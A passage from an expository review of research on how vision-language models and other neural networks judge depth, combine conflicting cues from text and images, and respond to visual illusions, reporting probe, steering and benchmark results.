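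If a model represents distance consistently, these differences should point in similar directions for different pictures. Min and colleagues measured this with coherence, the average cosine similarity between pairs of difference vectors. They first reversed the vectors for swaps in the opposite direction, so that all should point the same way. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors with the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. In every model, coherence was lower for distance than for left and right or above and below. Qwen2.5-VL-3B had a coherence of 0.37 for left and right and 0.04 for distance.

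They also measured how far the model's representation of height overlapped with its representation of distance, using the average difference vector for each relation:

overlap = ¼ [cos(above, far) + cos(below, close) − cos(above, close) − cos(below, far)].

An overlap of zero means that the two are independent on this measure. The overlap would be 0.5 if "above" pointed partly toward "far" (a cosine of 0.5) and partly away from "close" (a cosine of −0.5), and "below" did the reverse. NVILA had an overlap of 0.55 after 2 million examples, whereas RoboRefer, which started from the same base model, had 0.36. RoboRefer also had higher coherence for distance, at 0.18 compared with NVILA's 0.10.

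Models with more coherent distance representations were more accurate when the rule was wrong. Coherence measured in the artificial tunnel scenes correlated with accuracy on the contradicting questions about photographs, at 0.76 for EmbSpatial-Bench and 0.80 for CV-Bench. Overlap predicted accuracy less reliably. Molmo's overlap rose from 0.28 to 0.47 with training, yet its accuracy on the contradicting EmbSpatial-Bench questions improved from 34.9 to 39.5 per cent.

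These correlations do not show that better internal structure causes better answers. Most of the models were versions of the same three, so they were not independent cases. The vector at the end of the question may also reflect the answer the model is about to give, in which case a model that answers depth questions correctly would tend to have coherent differences for that reason alone.

Cui and colleagues changed the position information inside vision-language models without changing any pixels. The vision encoder, which processes the picture, divides it into patches and gives each one a code for its row and column. The researchers reversed the row codes, so that patches at the top had the codes of patches at the bottom. This changed 43.9 per cent of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's depth answers on CV-Bench, whereas reversing the column codes changed 19.7 per cent.

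Reversing the rows changed 51 per cent of the answers that had followed the height rule but only 17 per cent of those that had gone against it. Shuffling the rows had a similar but weaker effect, which suggests that the model needs intact row codes to use vertical position. But the effect was weaker in the 3B model, and the difference between the two groups of answers did not reappear on EmbSpatial-Bench.

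### Setting size or position against true depth

In *Seeing Depth but Choosing Cues in Vision-Language Models*, Zou and Marttinen separated the influence of vertical position from that of apparent size. They rendered pairs of simple shapes in a room with a checkerboard floor, at distances of between 2.5 and 7 m. There were 500 scenes in each of four sets:

- Consistent: the nearer object is both larger and lower in the picture.
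- Size conflict: the nearer object is smaller, and the two are at the same height in the picture.
- Position conflict: the nearer object is higher, and the two have the same apparent size.
- Decorrelated: size and vertical position vary independently of depth.

Other evidence still indicated the true order. The light came from the camera, fog thickened with distance, and the floor and walls were visible. But many of the objects hung in the air, so ground contact could not establish their order. The study did not test people on these scenes, so it is unclear how difficult they are.

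Accuracy fell sharply in all eleven models tested when size or position conflicted with depth. Qwen3-VL-8B answered 94.4 per cent of the consistent cases correctly, 50.2 per cent of the size conflicts and 42.8 per cent of the position conflicts. The last two figures are close to chance, so neither cue fully controlled its answers. LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B was right in only 7.4 per cent of position conflicts, so it nearly always chose the lower object as the nearer one. Position conflicts reduced accuracy more than size conflicts in eight of the eleven models. Models became steadily more likely to call the farther object nearer as the researchers enlarged it or moved it down.

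Zou and Marttinen then looked for natural conflicts in SUN RGB-D, a collection of indoor photographs with distances measured by depth cameras. When two objects differed clearly in vertical position, the lower one was nearer in 76.3 per cent of pairs. When they differed clearly in apparent size, the larger one was nearer in 58.1 per cent. Vertical position is the better guide to depth in these photographs. This is consistent with its stronger influence on the models, but does not show that such statistics caused that influence. Conflicts reduced accuracy less here than in the rendered scenes. Qwen3-VL-8B was right in 89.2 per cent of consistent pairs, 77.5 per cent of size conflicts and 75.0 per cent of position conflicts.

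### Reading the depth order with a probe

A wrong answer could mean that the model never extracted the depth order, or that it did and the answer depended on something else. To distinguish these possibilities, Zou and Marttinen used a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity. They fitted it in five steps:

1. Mark which patches of the picture each object covers. At the chosen layer, average the vectors for the patches of object A, then do the same for object B.
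2. Subtract the second average from the first to get one difference vector, d, for each scene.
3. Label each scene 1 if A is nearer and 0 if B is nearer, and rescale every entry of d so that all of them have the same average and spread across the training scenes.
4. Find the weights w and the constant b that best predict the labels through the formula p = σ(w·d + b). Here p is the predicted probability that A is nearer, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. A small penalty on large weights discourages the probe from fitting accidents of the training scenes.
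5. Convert the weights back to the original scale and divide by their length. This gives a direction v, and the number z = v·d is positive if the activity indicates that A is nearer and negative if it indicates B.

The choice of training scenes matters because, in ordinary photographs, a probe could predict the nearer object fairly well from vertical position alone. In the decorrelated scenes, the nearer object is as likely to be higher as lower, and as likely to be larger as smaller. Neither cue helps there, so the probe has to use something else in the activity that indicates depth.

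On the rendered position conflicts, the sign of z gave the correct order in 99.0 per cent of cases, although Qwen3-VL-8B answered only 42.8 per cent correctly. The information also seems to remain available until the model produces its answer. In a separate test on rendered scenes, a probe on the last input position identified the letter of the correct option with up to 91.3 per cent accuracy.

To check that the depth reading came from the picture, the researchers replaced the picture with a plain grey one and kept the direction v, the question and the marked object positions. For position conflicts in photographs, the probe's accuracy fell from 82.6 to 40.3 per cent, and it was about 40 per cent with a photograph of a different scene. Accuracy may have fallen below 50 per cent because the probe still relied partly on vertical position. The grey-image test preserved the objects' positions,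 and the researchers had chosen pairs in which position misleads. The probe also worked equally well on combinations of object types absent from its training data, so it had not merely learned that cups, for example, are usually nearer than sofas.

### Why a probe needs a blank image

Liao, Shen and colleagues (2026) showed in *Decodable Is Not Grounded* that a probe can mislead without this check. They asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B where one object was relative to another from the camera's point of view. A probe distinguished "above" from "below" cases 94 per cent of the time, but the model answered only 59 per cent correctly. Amplifying activity along a related direction raised the model's accuracy to 79 per cent. These results seemed to show that the model contained visual information it had failed to use.

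Liao and colleagues then gave the model a grey rectangle instead of each picture. Its accuracy stayed at about 60 per cent, and the amplification still added 19 points, compared with 21 when the picture was present. The improvement therefore depended very little on the picture. Liao and colleagues attribute the result to a habit of answering "above", but this cannot fully explain it. Always answering "above" would score 50 per cent when "above" and "below" cases count equally, and the model scored 70 per cent on that measure without a picture. The names of the objects probably helped, since a lamp is more often above a table than below it.

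On questions about front and back, a probe reached 77 per cent accuracy, but the model answered only 31 per cent correctly with the picture and 45 per cent without it. The picture pushed the model towards wrong answers. Among the fourteen models that Liao and colleagues tested, the larger ones tended to show the same effect.

On two other benchmarks, the same model correctly answered 73 per cent of questions about which object was closer to the camera and 99.5 per cent of questions about objects in front of or behind one another on a table, so this reversal is not a general failure to judge depth. Liao and colleagues suspect that the model learned a different convention for directions than the first benchmark uses. The words "front" and "back" do not fully explain the errors, because accuracy was still only 33 per cent when they asked about "closer" and "farther" instead.

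A probe can therefore succeed because of the picture, the wording of the question or both. Liao and colleagues used the blank image to check the model's answers and the effect of amplification, while Zou and Marttinen used it to check the probe. The depth signal Zou and Marttinen found does depend on the picture.

That check still doesn't show which feature of the picture the probe relies on. In the rendered scenes, fog and light from the camera change an object's appearance with distance, so the probe might be relying on brightness or contrast. Either would be enough to answer these questions correctly, but might not indicate depth in a room with ordinary lighting. The researchers fitted a new direction for the photographs, so the 99.0 per cent result is little evidence of how well one depth signal works across different kinds of picture.

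### Strengthening the depth signal

Zou and Marttinen tested whether the signal can affect answers by changing the model's activity while it processed the picture. They calculated z for the two objects. If z was positive, they added a multiple of v to every vector belonging to object A and subtracted it from every vector belonging to object B. If z was negative, they did the reverse. Later layers then processed the altered vectors as usual. The method strengthens the depth order indicated by the probe, without using the true order of the test scene.

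If m is the average length of the vectors at that layer and α is the chosen strength, the change turns z into

z + 2αm when z is positive, or z − 2αm when z is negative.

The researchers chose the layer and α on separate examples and rejected settings that lowered accuracy on consistent cases by more than 2 percentage points. For Qwen3-VL-8B in the rendered scenes, α was 1, so the added vector was as long as an average vector at that layer. Because this change is large, the result shows that later layers can respond to the depth direction, but not that it normally influences them much.

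The table shows accuracy in per cent before and after the change for six of the nine models in this test.

| Model | Rendered, position conflict | Rendered, size conflict | Photographs, position conflict | Photographs, size conflict | Photographs, consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 42.8 → 71.4 | 50.2 → 90.8 | 75.0 → 80.6 | 77.5 → 78.9 | 89.2 → 87.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 45.0 → 84.4 | 34.6 → 85.0 | 69.4 → 77.8 | 75.6 → 76.1 | 89.2 → 86.2 |
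| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 7.4 → 47.0 | 42.0 → 83.6 | 46.5 → 61.8 | 53.1 → 65.1 | 86.2 → 85.2 |
| InternVL3-38B | 24.2 → 32.2 | 39.0 → 44.8 | 63.2 → 63.2 | 70.8 → 70.8 | 87.5 → 87.5 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 34.0 → 37.6 | 43.2 → 51.8 | 39.6 → 38.2 | 60.3 → 52.6 | 85.2 → 78.4 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 46.8 → 57.0 | 32.6 → 53.4 | 52.8 → 47.2 | 64.1 → 57.4 | 86.9 → 78.0 |

The gains for Qwen3-VL-8B in the rendered scenes depended on which direction the researchers added and where. Random directions left accuracy on conflicts almost unchanged, and reversing the depth direction shifted answers the opposite way. Adding the depth direction at the point where the model produces its answer, instead of to the two objects, had little effect. Telling the model not to rely on size and position lowered its accuracy slightly, to 45.6 per cent on size conflicts and 36.0 per cent on position conflicts. Even giving it a depth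 map from another network raised accuracy on position conflicts only to 51.8 per cent.

The benefits were much smaller on photographs. Qwen3-VL-8B answered about eight more of the 144 position conflicts correctly, but its accuracy on consistent pairs fell slightly. Both Gemma models got worse on all three sets of photographs, although the 12B model's decline on position conflicts was within the margin of error. InternVL3-38B's accuracy did not change on any of the three sets.

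These failures had different causes in different models. For Qwen3-VL-8B and LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B, most new errors on consistent photographs occurred when the probe had predicted the wrong depth order, so the change strengthened a mistake. For Gemma-4-12B, most occurred even though the probe had predicted the right order. A direction in a model's activity that predicts depth well therefore can't always be used to correct the model's answers.

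On outside benchmarks, the change rarely helped. Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on the depth questions in CV-Bench fell from 95.7 to 93.5 per cent, and the 32B version's from 95.5 to 93.6. On SpatialTunnel, both models' accuracy changed by less than half a percentage point. The only sizeable gain, from 69.2 to 84.6 per cent, was two more correct answers on a set of 13 conflict questions.

### When a model has the information but does not use it

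Zou and Marttinen's rendered scenes provide the clearest evidence that a model can represent the correct depth order and still give the wrong answer. In photographs with position conflicts, the probe was right in 82.6 per cent of cases and Qwen3-VL-8B's answers in 75.0 per cent, a gap of about 8 points compared with 56 in the rendered scenes. Much of the error in photographs may come from imperfect information about depth as well as from a failure to use it.

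Developers would need to improve the vision encoder or its input if the encoder had never extracted the depth order, but if it already has, they need to change how the rest of the model uses that information. Cui and colleagues found support for the second possibility when they swapped parts between SpatialLadder and the model it came from. Combining the original vision encoder with SpatialLadder's language part reproduced the whole gain on questions about left, right, above and below. But the same combination scored only 39.1 per cent on the 64 depth questions that contradict the height rule, compared with 54.7 per cent for the original model. Retraining the language part had made it use the encoder's output less well on these questions.

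Researchers have found a similar mismatch in image classifiers, whose internal activity can contain shape information that has little effect on their labels. A successful probe is therefore weak evidence that a system will behave well when cues conflict. A developer could compare the probe's output with the model's answer and check the cases where they disagree, but this would miss cases in which both are wrong. The probe would also have to be trained without the misleading cue, so the developer would need to know which cue to remove. Testing the model's answers on cases where cues conflict is more direct, but it too can expose reliance only on cues that someone has thought to vary.

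## Whether networks weight evidence by its reliability

An ideal observer relies less on a cue as it becomes noisier. The tests of vision-language models described so far set one cue against another but kept every picture equally clear, so they could not show whether networks make this adjustment. Researchers have looked for the adjustment in small networks trained from scratch to combine cues and in large models not trained for that purpose.

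### Networks trained to combine cues

Orhan and Ma (2016), in *Efficient Probabilistic Inference in Generic Neural Networks Trained with Non-Probabilistic Feedback*, trained small networks on nine tasks that psychologists use to study perception. In the cue-combination task, each cue was the activity of 50 simulated neurons, each of which responded most strongly to a particular value. A setting called the gain multiplied the neurons' average activity, and they fired randomly around that average. A higher gain made the cue more reliable. During training, the network received the correct value after each trial but no information about how reliable either cue was.

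In the most demanding version, Orhan and Ma trained the network on only 50 examples. The two cues always agreed and had the same gain, either both low or both high. They then tested the network with gains that differed by up to a factor of five, and with cues that disagreed. The network shifted its weights towards the cue with the higher gain, much as an ideal observer would. Across all the combinations of gains, its error was 10.9 per cent above the lowest possible.

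Much of this success comes from how the input represents reliability. If the observer has no strong prior, the best estimate is roughly the average of the neurons' preferred values, weighted by their activity. Suppose one cue indicates 10 m with a gain of 20 and the other indicates 13 m with a gain of 5. The first cue supplies 80 per cent of the activity, so the weighted average is 10.6 m, the same answer that reliability weighting gave for the parked car. The network can therefore weight the cues correctly without calculating their reliability separately.

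Orhan and Ma also tried inputs in which reliability altered the activity in more complicated ways, and the trained networks still came close to the optimum. In another test, they froze the inner layer of a network trained on two cues and built it into a larger network that had to combine those cues with a third. The larger network also performed almost optimally, which requires information about the combined reliability of the first two cues. The frozen layer had kept that information although its original task did not require it.

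A network can also learn when to keep two signals apart. *How multisensory neurons solve causal inference* (Rideaux, Storrs and colleagues, 2021) describes a network called MultiNet, trained on moving images paired with simulated signals from the balance organs of the inner ear. For each pair, the network had to estimate the average of the two velocities, the difference between them, and whether both signals came from the same event. A train passenger who sees the next train move makes a similar judgement, because either train could be the one moving.

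MultiNet was trained to estimate the unweighted average of the two signals, regardless of their reliability. But when the researchers introduced a small conflict between the signals, its estimates lay closer to the more reliable one. This may be because it was trained to minimise squared error. Such a network can reduce its error by pulling an uncertain velocity towards the middle of the range in its training data, so the noisier signal has less effect on the average.

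MultiNet correctly judged whether the signals shared a cause about 85 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. However, Rideaux and colleagues had labelled two signals as sharing a cause whenever their velocities differed by less than the median difference. MultiNet therefore learned to judge whether two velocities were similar, which is only one kind of evidence about a common cause.

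These experiments show that ordinary training can produce near-optimal weighting, at least when the training task rewards it, but not that it usually will. Ghosh and Butler warn that networks with different designs, training data or even random starting values can learn different solutions, and they want researchers to report how often a result appears.

### Adding up evidence from a passage and a picture

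Developers of vision-language models do not normally train them on cues of known reliability. Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026) studied how these models combine conflicting sources in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*. They collected 2,765 questions about scanned documents, everyday photographs and real-world scenes, each with an image that supported one answer and a passage that supported another. In one example, the question is what colour the sky is, the photograph shows a blue sky and the passage describes it as overcast and grey.

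The researchers blurred the image at six levels, from none to very heavy, and replaced between 0 and 100 per cent of the passage's words with random ones, also at six levels. Combining these levels gave 36 versions of every question. They tested four open-weight models: Qwen2.5-VL-3B, Qwen3.5-4B, Gemma3-4B and GLM-4.6V-Flash.

The researchers measured each model's preference as log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of the text's answer to the probability of the image's answer. Zero means that the two answers are equally likely, and a positive value means that the model favours the text's answer. Because answers can differ in length, they averaged the log-probability over the tokens in each answer.

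Log-odds are convenient because they turn Bayes' rule into addition. Let T be the text's answer and V the image's answer. If the passage and the image are independent sources of evidence about which answer is right, then

odds of T after seeing both = prior odds × P(passage | T)/P(passage | V) × P(image | T)/P(image | V).

Taking logarithms gives

s = π + e_T + e_V,

where s is the final preference, π is the preference before seeing either source, e_T is the evidence from the text and e_V the evidence from the image. The image's evidence is usually negative, because it favours the other answer.

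All three terms on the right can be measured. Asking the question with neither source gives π. Asking it with only the passage gives π + e_T, so subtracting π leaves the text's evidence, and the same procedure with only the image gives e_V. Barua and colleagues then allowed a model to count each source for more or less than it should:

s = π + β_T e_T + β_V e_V.

The weights β_T and β_V are fixed for each model and set of questions. Both would equal 1 for an observer who counted each source in full.

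Unlike the weights in the car example, these don't change with each cue's reliability. Reliability instead affects the evidence itself. Suppose the car must be at either 10 m or 13 m. A measurement of 10 m with an SD of 1 m gives evidence of 3²/(2 × 1²) = 4.5 in favour of 10 m. A measurement of 13 m with an SD of 2 m gives only 3²/(2 × 2²) = 1.125 in favour of 13 m. The noisier measurement counts for less even though both have a weight of 1.

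### How well the rule predicts

For each model and set of questions, Barua and colleagues fitted the two weights using only the 11 conditions with at most one source degraded. They then predicted the model's preferences on new questions in the 25 conditions with both sources degraded. The table gives R², the share of the variation in preferences that a rule accounts for, averaged over the three sets of questions. The last two columns give ranges across the sets. The evidence ratio is for sources that were not degraded.

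| Model | R², follow the more confident source | R², both weights 1 | R², fitted weights | Text weight ÷ image weight | Text evidence ÷ image evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 1.06–1.45 | 1.4–2.7 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.80 | 0.56–0.68 | 1.4–2.9 |
| Gemma3-4B | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.96–1.27 | 1.4–3.8 |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.56–0.65 | 1.9–3.1 |

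A rule that follows the more confident source did much worse, so the models combined the sources to some extent. Scarfe recommended this comparison for experiments on people. Letting the effect of one source depend on the other raised R² by no more than 0.001. Larger versions of three of the models gave similar results.

The researchers also tested the weights on other kinds of damage, blacking out parts of the images and rewriting the passages to be progressively vaguer. The first version of one passage described a brand name clearly visible on a pair of skis, and the last gave no information about the brand. Weights fitted to the blur and random words predicted preferences almost as well as weights fitted to the new conditions, with R² at most 0.021 lower.

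The rule still describes the models' behaviour without explaining where the weights come from. Ernst and Banks calculated their weights in advance from each sense's measured noise, whereas Barua and colleagues had to fit two numbers for each model and set of questions. The prior also had less influence on Qwen3.5-4B than Bayes' rule requires. The log-odds only approximate the answers a user would see. When the models could reason before choosing between the answers, their choice matched the sign of the log-odds in 75 to 82 per cent of cases, excluding choices that changed with the order of the options.

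### Following the text while favouring the image

Qwen3.5-4B usually followed the text on the real-world scenes, although it gave the image more weight. The average values for undamaged sources show how. The text's evidence was 4.768 and its weight 0.477. The image's evidence was −1.653 and its weight 0.707. The prior was −0.102. The predicted preference is therefore

−0.102 + 0.477 × 4.768 + 0.707 × (−1.653) ≈ −0.10 + 2.27 − 1.17 ≈ 1.0,

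which corresponds to a probability of about 73 per cent for the text's answer. The text's evidence was nearly three times as strong as the image's, more than enough to make up for its lower weight. If random words had reduced the text's evidence below about 2.7, the image's answer would have become the more likely one.

On the scanned documents, the same model's image evidence was almost twice as strong, at −3.029, so the weighted contributions of the two sources nearly cancelled out. A model can therefore seem to favor text in one test and images in another with little change in the weights it gives them.

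Barua and colleagues use this to reinterpret an earlier report by Deng and colleagues that such models have a "blind faith in text". The passages usually state an answer outright, while a model has to extract one from the image. Models also misread some images. Given only the undamaged image, they favoured its intended answer in 69 to 91 per cent of cases, compared with 92 to 96 per cent when given only the passage.

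Qwen3.5-4B and GLM-4.6V-Flash weighted images more heavily whether the researchers fitted individual questions or averages. The other two models' weights are less certain. On the real-world scenes, fitting averages instead of individual questions lowered the ratio of text weight to image weight from 1.44 to 1.09 for Qwen2.5-VL-3B and from 1.27 to 0.95 for Gemma3-4B.

*When Modalities Conflict* (2025) separates a model's relative uncertainty about two sources from its underlying preference between them. Across the models and datasets tested, a model became steadily less likely to follow a source as its uncertainty about that source grew relative to its uncertainty about the other. The study measures the model's preference by the level of relative uncertainty at which it followed both sources equally often. Near that level, the answer indicated by the model's internal activity switched back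 and forth from layer to layer.

### Accurate models that combine cues badly

Conflicts between a passage and an image have no correct answer, so they cannot show whether combining the sources makes a model more accurate. Ma, Wang and Fountas (2025), in *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs*, used tasks that do have one. Their benchmark, BayesBench, asks a model to estimate:

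- the position of a marker on a line
- the ratio of two lines' lengths
- the straight-line distance between the ends of a winding path
- the duration of a conversation from its transcript.

The first three tasks come as text, as an image or as both. In the text versions, a line is a row of typed characters and a path is a written description. Ma and colleagues tested nine models, which developers have since replaced with newer ones. They scored error relative to an observer who always guesses the middle of the range and so scores 1. They then compared each model's error when given both inputs with the error it would have if its text-only and image-only answers were combined and weighted by reliability.

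GPT-5 Mini was among the most accurate models but combined text and images poorly. On the path task, its error was about 0.01 with text and 0.2 with images. If these errors are unbiased and independent, the text is 400 times as reliable as the image, so the image should get only about 0.25 per cent of the weight. The image still influenced the model's answers when it had both. GPT-5 Mini was the only model whose reasoning the researchers could not switch off, and they attribute its near-perfect text answers to that.

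Llama-4 Maverick did better than the reliability-weighted reference. This is possible because the reference is only the best *linear* combination of two separate answers, and a model that receives both inputs together may be able to use information that neither answer contains. Llama-4 Maverick was most accurate with both inputs on all three tasks, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o improved with both on only two.

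The benchmark also has a consistency score, which tests whether a model relies more on its prior when it should. Ma and colleagues made five changes to each task, such as blurring the images, providing a longer history of earlier trials, or telling the model that the data were noisy. They then estimated how strongly the model's answers were drawn towards a fixed value. For each change, a model gained a point if that pull grew or stayed the same and lost one if it shrank. A model that almost ignored the input got no points. Over three tasks, scores could range from −15 to 15.

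GPT-5 Mini had the highest total, about 11.9. The score ignores the size of each adjustment, so a model can earn credit for adjusting in the right direction while still giving a poor cue far too much weight. Only two of the five changes affected how clear the image was, and one of the others explicitly told the model to behave like a Bayesian observer. A high score is therefore limited evidence that a model tracks reliability without being told to.

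### When a clear source is wrong

Blurring an image or scrambling a passage makes it harder to read, but a legible source can still be false or irrelevant. A model's smooth response to blur reveals little about whether it can detect such sources. Barua and colleagues fitted a rule that adds the evidence from the image to the evidence from the text, and they measured the image's evidence from the model's answers when it saw the image alone. Blur makes those answers less certain, which reduces the image's evidence and moves the total towards the text. Any system that adds up evidence will behave this way, whether or not it has information about how often each source is right.

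An observer who knew that passages are sometimes wrong would limit how much a clear one could count. Suppose one passage in five names the wrong answer. Then even the clearest passage can provide evidence no stronger than log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. With the image evidence and prior from the real-world scenes, and full weight on both sources, the total is 1.39 − 1.65 − 0.10 = −0.36, so the observer should choose the answer the image supports. Qwen3.5-4B's fitted weight on text roughly halves the evidence from every passage but does not cap it, so a false passage that is emphatic enough will still determine the answer.

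Depth cues can also be reliable but biased. When a camera tilts, the point where a car meets the road remains just as sharp, but an observer who ignores the tilt will misjudge the car's distance. Reliability measures only how much estimates scatter, so it does not reflect an error that is the same every time. Battaglia and colleagues drew a related distinction between reliability and trust to explain why people underuse touch.

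Even the response to poor legibility varies from task to task. In *Which Source Wins?*, Ghosh, Gupta and Wang (2026) tested six small open models on two kinds of conflict. In one, the model received an arithmetic problem as text and a different problem as a picture of text. In the other, it received a chart and a written report that supported different answers to the same question. The researchers degraded one source at a time and measured how far the model's preference moved towards the other source.

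On the arithmetic problems, five of the six models shifted more when the text was degraded than when the picture was, but on the charts, all six shifted more when the chart was degraded than when the report was. For example, Qwen2-VL-2B's log-odds on one set of arithmetic problems typically shifted by 1.19 when the text was degraded and 0.06 when the picture was. On the charts, they shifted by 2.96 for a degraded chart and 1.69 for a degraded report. This difference between the tasks remained after the researchers replaced the charts with pictures of tables, and after they adjusted for how much accuracy each source lost when shown alone.

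Barua and colleagues' rule could accommodate some of this, since both the evidence and the weights can vary between tasks. But the result means that a developer who measures a model's response to degraded text in one task cannot assume it will be the same in another. Ghosh and colleagues also caution that they tested legibility, not factual reliability. A direct test would keep both sources equally clear, vary how often each was right, and check whether the model changed how much weight it gave each source after seeing the correct answers.

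BayesBench includes a simpler test of misleading information, in which the prompt gives a deliberately biased range for earlier observations. The models' errors generally increased as their estimates moved towards this range. An ideal observer who trusted the range would make the same errors, so the models failed by accepting it, even if they combined it correctly with the other information.

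## Visual illusions as tests of networks

In a visual illusion, most people make the same mistake about a figure, and often keep seeing it wrongly after they learn the truth. Correct judgements reveal little about how an observer reached them, because observers with different priors will agree when the evidence is good. When the evidence is weak, the prior has more influence, so the direction of an error can reveal what the observer expected.

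### How a preference for slow motion explains several illusions

Weiss, Simoncelli and Adelson (2002), in *Motion illusions as optimal percepts*, traced several errors in how people see moving patterns to the single assumption that things usually stand still or move slowly. Their ideal observer combines noisy measurements of motion with a Gaussian prior centred on zero speed. According to *Learning what to expect (in visual perception)*, this prior improves average performance in natural conditions because most objects are static or slow.

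Suppose a striped pattern drifts at speed v. The observer's estimate is a weighted average of the measured speed and zero. The measurement's reliability grows with the square of the pattern's contrast, c, so

estimated speed = v × c² / (c² + k),

where k is larger if the measurements are noisier or the prior is narrower. If k is 0.04, a pattern with 80 per cent contrast seems to move at 94 per cent of its true speed, and one with 20 per cent contrast at half its true speed. People also see low-contrast patterns as slower, which may be why drivers tend to speed up in fog.

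The same prior explains an error in perceived direction. A straight edge reveals only the motion at right angles to itself, which is called the aperture problem. Suppose a thin rhombus moves to the right, and its sides face 40 and 50 degrees below the horizontal. Rightward motion fits both pairs of sides exactly, but a diagonal motion at about 70 per cent of the speed fits them almost as well. Ignoring the corners, and for one value of its only free parameter, the model estimates a direction 2 degrees below the horizontal at high contrast and 37 degrees below it at a tenth of that contrast. For a fatter rhombus, whose sides face 10 and 80 degrees below the horizontal, no slow diagonal motion fits both pairs, and the low-contrast estimate is only 2 degrees from the true direction.

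People make the same errors. Weiss and colleagues showed three people low-contrast rhombuses ranging from thin to fat, and the model closely fitted their judgements of direction. No setting of the model's free parameter could have produced the opposite result, with greater accuracy for thin rhombuses than for fat ones.

The model predicts the size of the speed illusion less accurately. In the example, it predicts that the pattern at 20 per cent contrast will seem to move at 53 per cent of the speed of the pattern at 80 per cent. Halving both contrasts would reduce the predicted figure to 25 per cent, whereas people's judgements depend mainly on the ratio of the two contrasts. A later version that used perceived rather than physical contrast fit the data better. Weiss and colleagues also had no direct evidence for the prior, which they inferred from the errors it explains.

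### Networks that make the same mistakes

Networks can become susceptible to illusions without being trained on them. In *Convolutional Neural Networks Deceived by Visual Illusions*, Gomez-Villa, Martín and colleagues (2018) tested networks trained to remove noise or blur from pictures, or to correct for the colour of the light. The networks reproduced human responses to illusions to an extent that depended on the network's design and the size of the pattern. Their follow-up, *Visual Illusions Also Deceive Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019), found that networks trained on natural images were susceptible to brightness and colour illusions, but could still respond significantly differently from people.

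In *But Still It Moves*, Rideaux and Welchman (2020) challenged the slow-motion account with MotionNet, a small network trained to identify the speed and direction of moving patches of photographs. All eight speeds were equally common in training, so the training did not favor slow motion. The network still estimated lower speeds for low-contrast patterns, and it misjudged the direction of a thin, low-contrast rhombus as people do.

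Rideaux and Welchman traced the speed illusion to a property of photographs. Neighbouring points in a photograph tend to be similar, so a patch changes less from frame to frame when it moves slowly than when it moves fast. Low contrast across space and time is therefore a weak cue to slow motion. A network trained on images with this relation reversed judged low-contrast patterns to be faster. Training on mostly slow or mostly fast motion did not reverse the illusion.

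They then tested eight people with a pattern whose speed varied, which made its speed harder to judge without lowering its contrast. If people rely on a slow-motion prior, this uncertainty should also make the pattern seem slower. People's judgements varied more than they did at low contrast, but the pattern did not seem significantly slower. This supports the contrast explanation, although the sample was small. The prior could also still be correct if people measured the speed precisely at each moment and were uncertain only about how to summarise it. An illusion can therefore show that an observer has learned some regularity without showing which one.

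### Misjudging gloss

People often judge a bumpy surface to be glossier than a flatter one made of the same material. Storrs, Anderson and Fleming (2021), in *Unsupervised learning predicts human perception and misperception of gloss*, tested whether a network could acquire this error without learning what gloss is. They trained it on 10,000 unlabelled, computer-generated pictures of bumpy surfaces to summarise each picture in ten numbers and to predict its pixels. For comparison, they trained a second network on the same pictures to label each surface as high or low gloss.

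The network trained without labels represented each picture as ten numbers, and a linear probe could use them to distinguish glossy from matte surfaces with 99.3 per cent accuracy. The researchers used the probe's output as a gloss rating for 50 new pictures and compared it with ratings from 20 people. The probe's output accounted for 84 per cent of the variation in people's ratings. The surfaces' true reflectance accounted for 73 per cent, and the network trained on labels accounted for 40 per cent.

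The network trained without labels also predicted people's errors. In 20 sequences of pictures, the surface became bumpier while its material stayed the same. People usually judged the surface to be glossier as the bumps deepened, but in seven sequences their gloss judgements peaked at an intermediate depth. In 18 of the 20 sequences, the network correctly predicted which pattern people would show. The network trained on labels predicted roughly the opposite of what people reported for almost every sequence.

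Both networks were given the same pictures, so the pictures alone cannot explain the human-like errors. The networks differed in design as well as task, but the result held for most of the variants Storrs and colleagues tried.

A simpler process may produce similar errors. In *Human gloss perception reproduced by tiny neural networks*, Morimoto, Akbarinia and colleagues (2026) collected gloss judgements from 295 people on 3,888 pictures and trained networks to reproduce them. The output of a network with a single filter, which mainly detected bright spots and diagonal streaks, had a correlation of 0.65 with human judgements. A much larger network, trained on true reflectance with many extra pictures, had a correlation of about 0.9 with true reflectance but less than 0.5 with human judgements. The small network's resemblance to people is less surprising than the 2021 network's, because the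 small network was trained on human judgements. But it shows that an observer may not need a detailed model of surfaces and lighting to make many of the same errors as people.

### Recognising an illusion that is not there

Famous illusions are harder to use as tests of vision-language models, because the models' training data include these illusions along with explanations of them. A model that outputs "the top line looks longer" may be repeating what it has learned about the figure.

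Ullman (2024), in *The Illusion-Illusion*, altered ten well-known illusions so that they were no longer deceptive. In one figure, for example, two circles that are usually the same size were different sizes. GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Gemini, the strongest of the eight models tested, treated most of the altered figures as illusions, and nearly all of them when the question began "In the following visual illusion". They even described some plain control pictures as illusions. The test used few pictures, and Ullman alone scored the answers.

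In *Do Large Vision-Language Models Distinguish between the Actual and Apparent Features*, Shinozaki, Doi and colleagues (2025) added fixed answer options and a comparison with 52 people. They asked what each figure was really like and how it appeared. GPT-4o answered both questions correctly for 21 of 28 genuine illusions, a higher rate than people achieved. But when they altered those 21 figures so that the apparent difference was real, GPT-4o answered both correctly for only three. Claude 3.5 went from 17 correct to none, while people made no errors on the altered figures.

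Memory of the illusion does not fully explain these failures. The researchers also removed the inducers, the parts of a figure that cause the illusion, such as the ring of discs around each circle. GPT-4o then answered correctly for 11 of its 21 altered figures, but Claude 3.5 did so for only two of its 17. Shinozaki and colleagues suggest that models may tend to answer "the same" when two shapes look similar.

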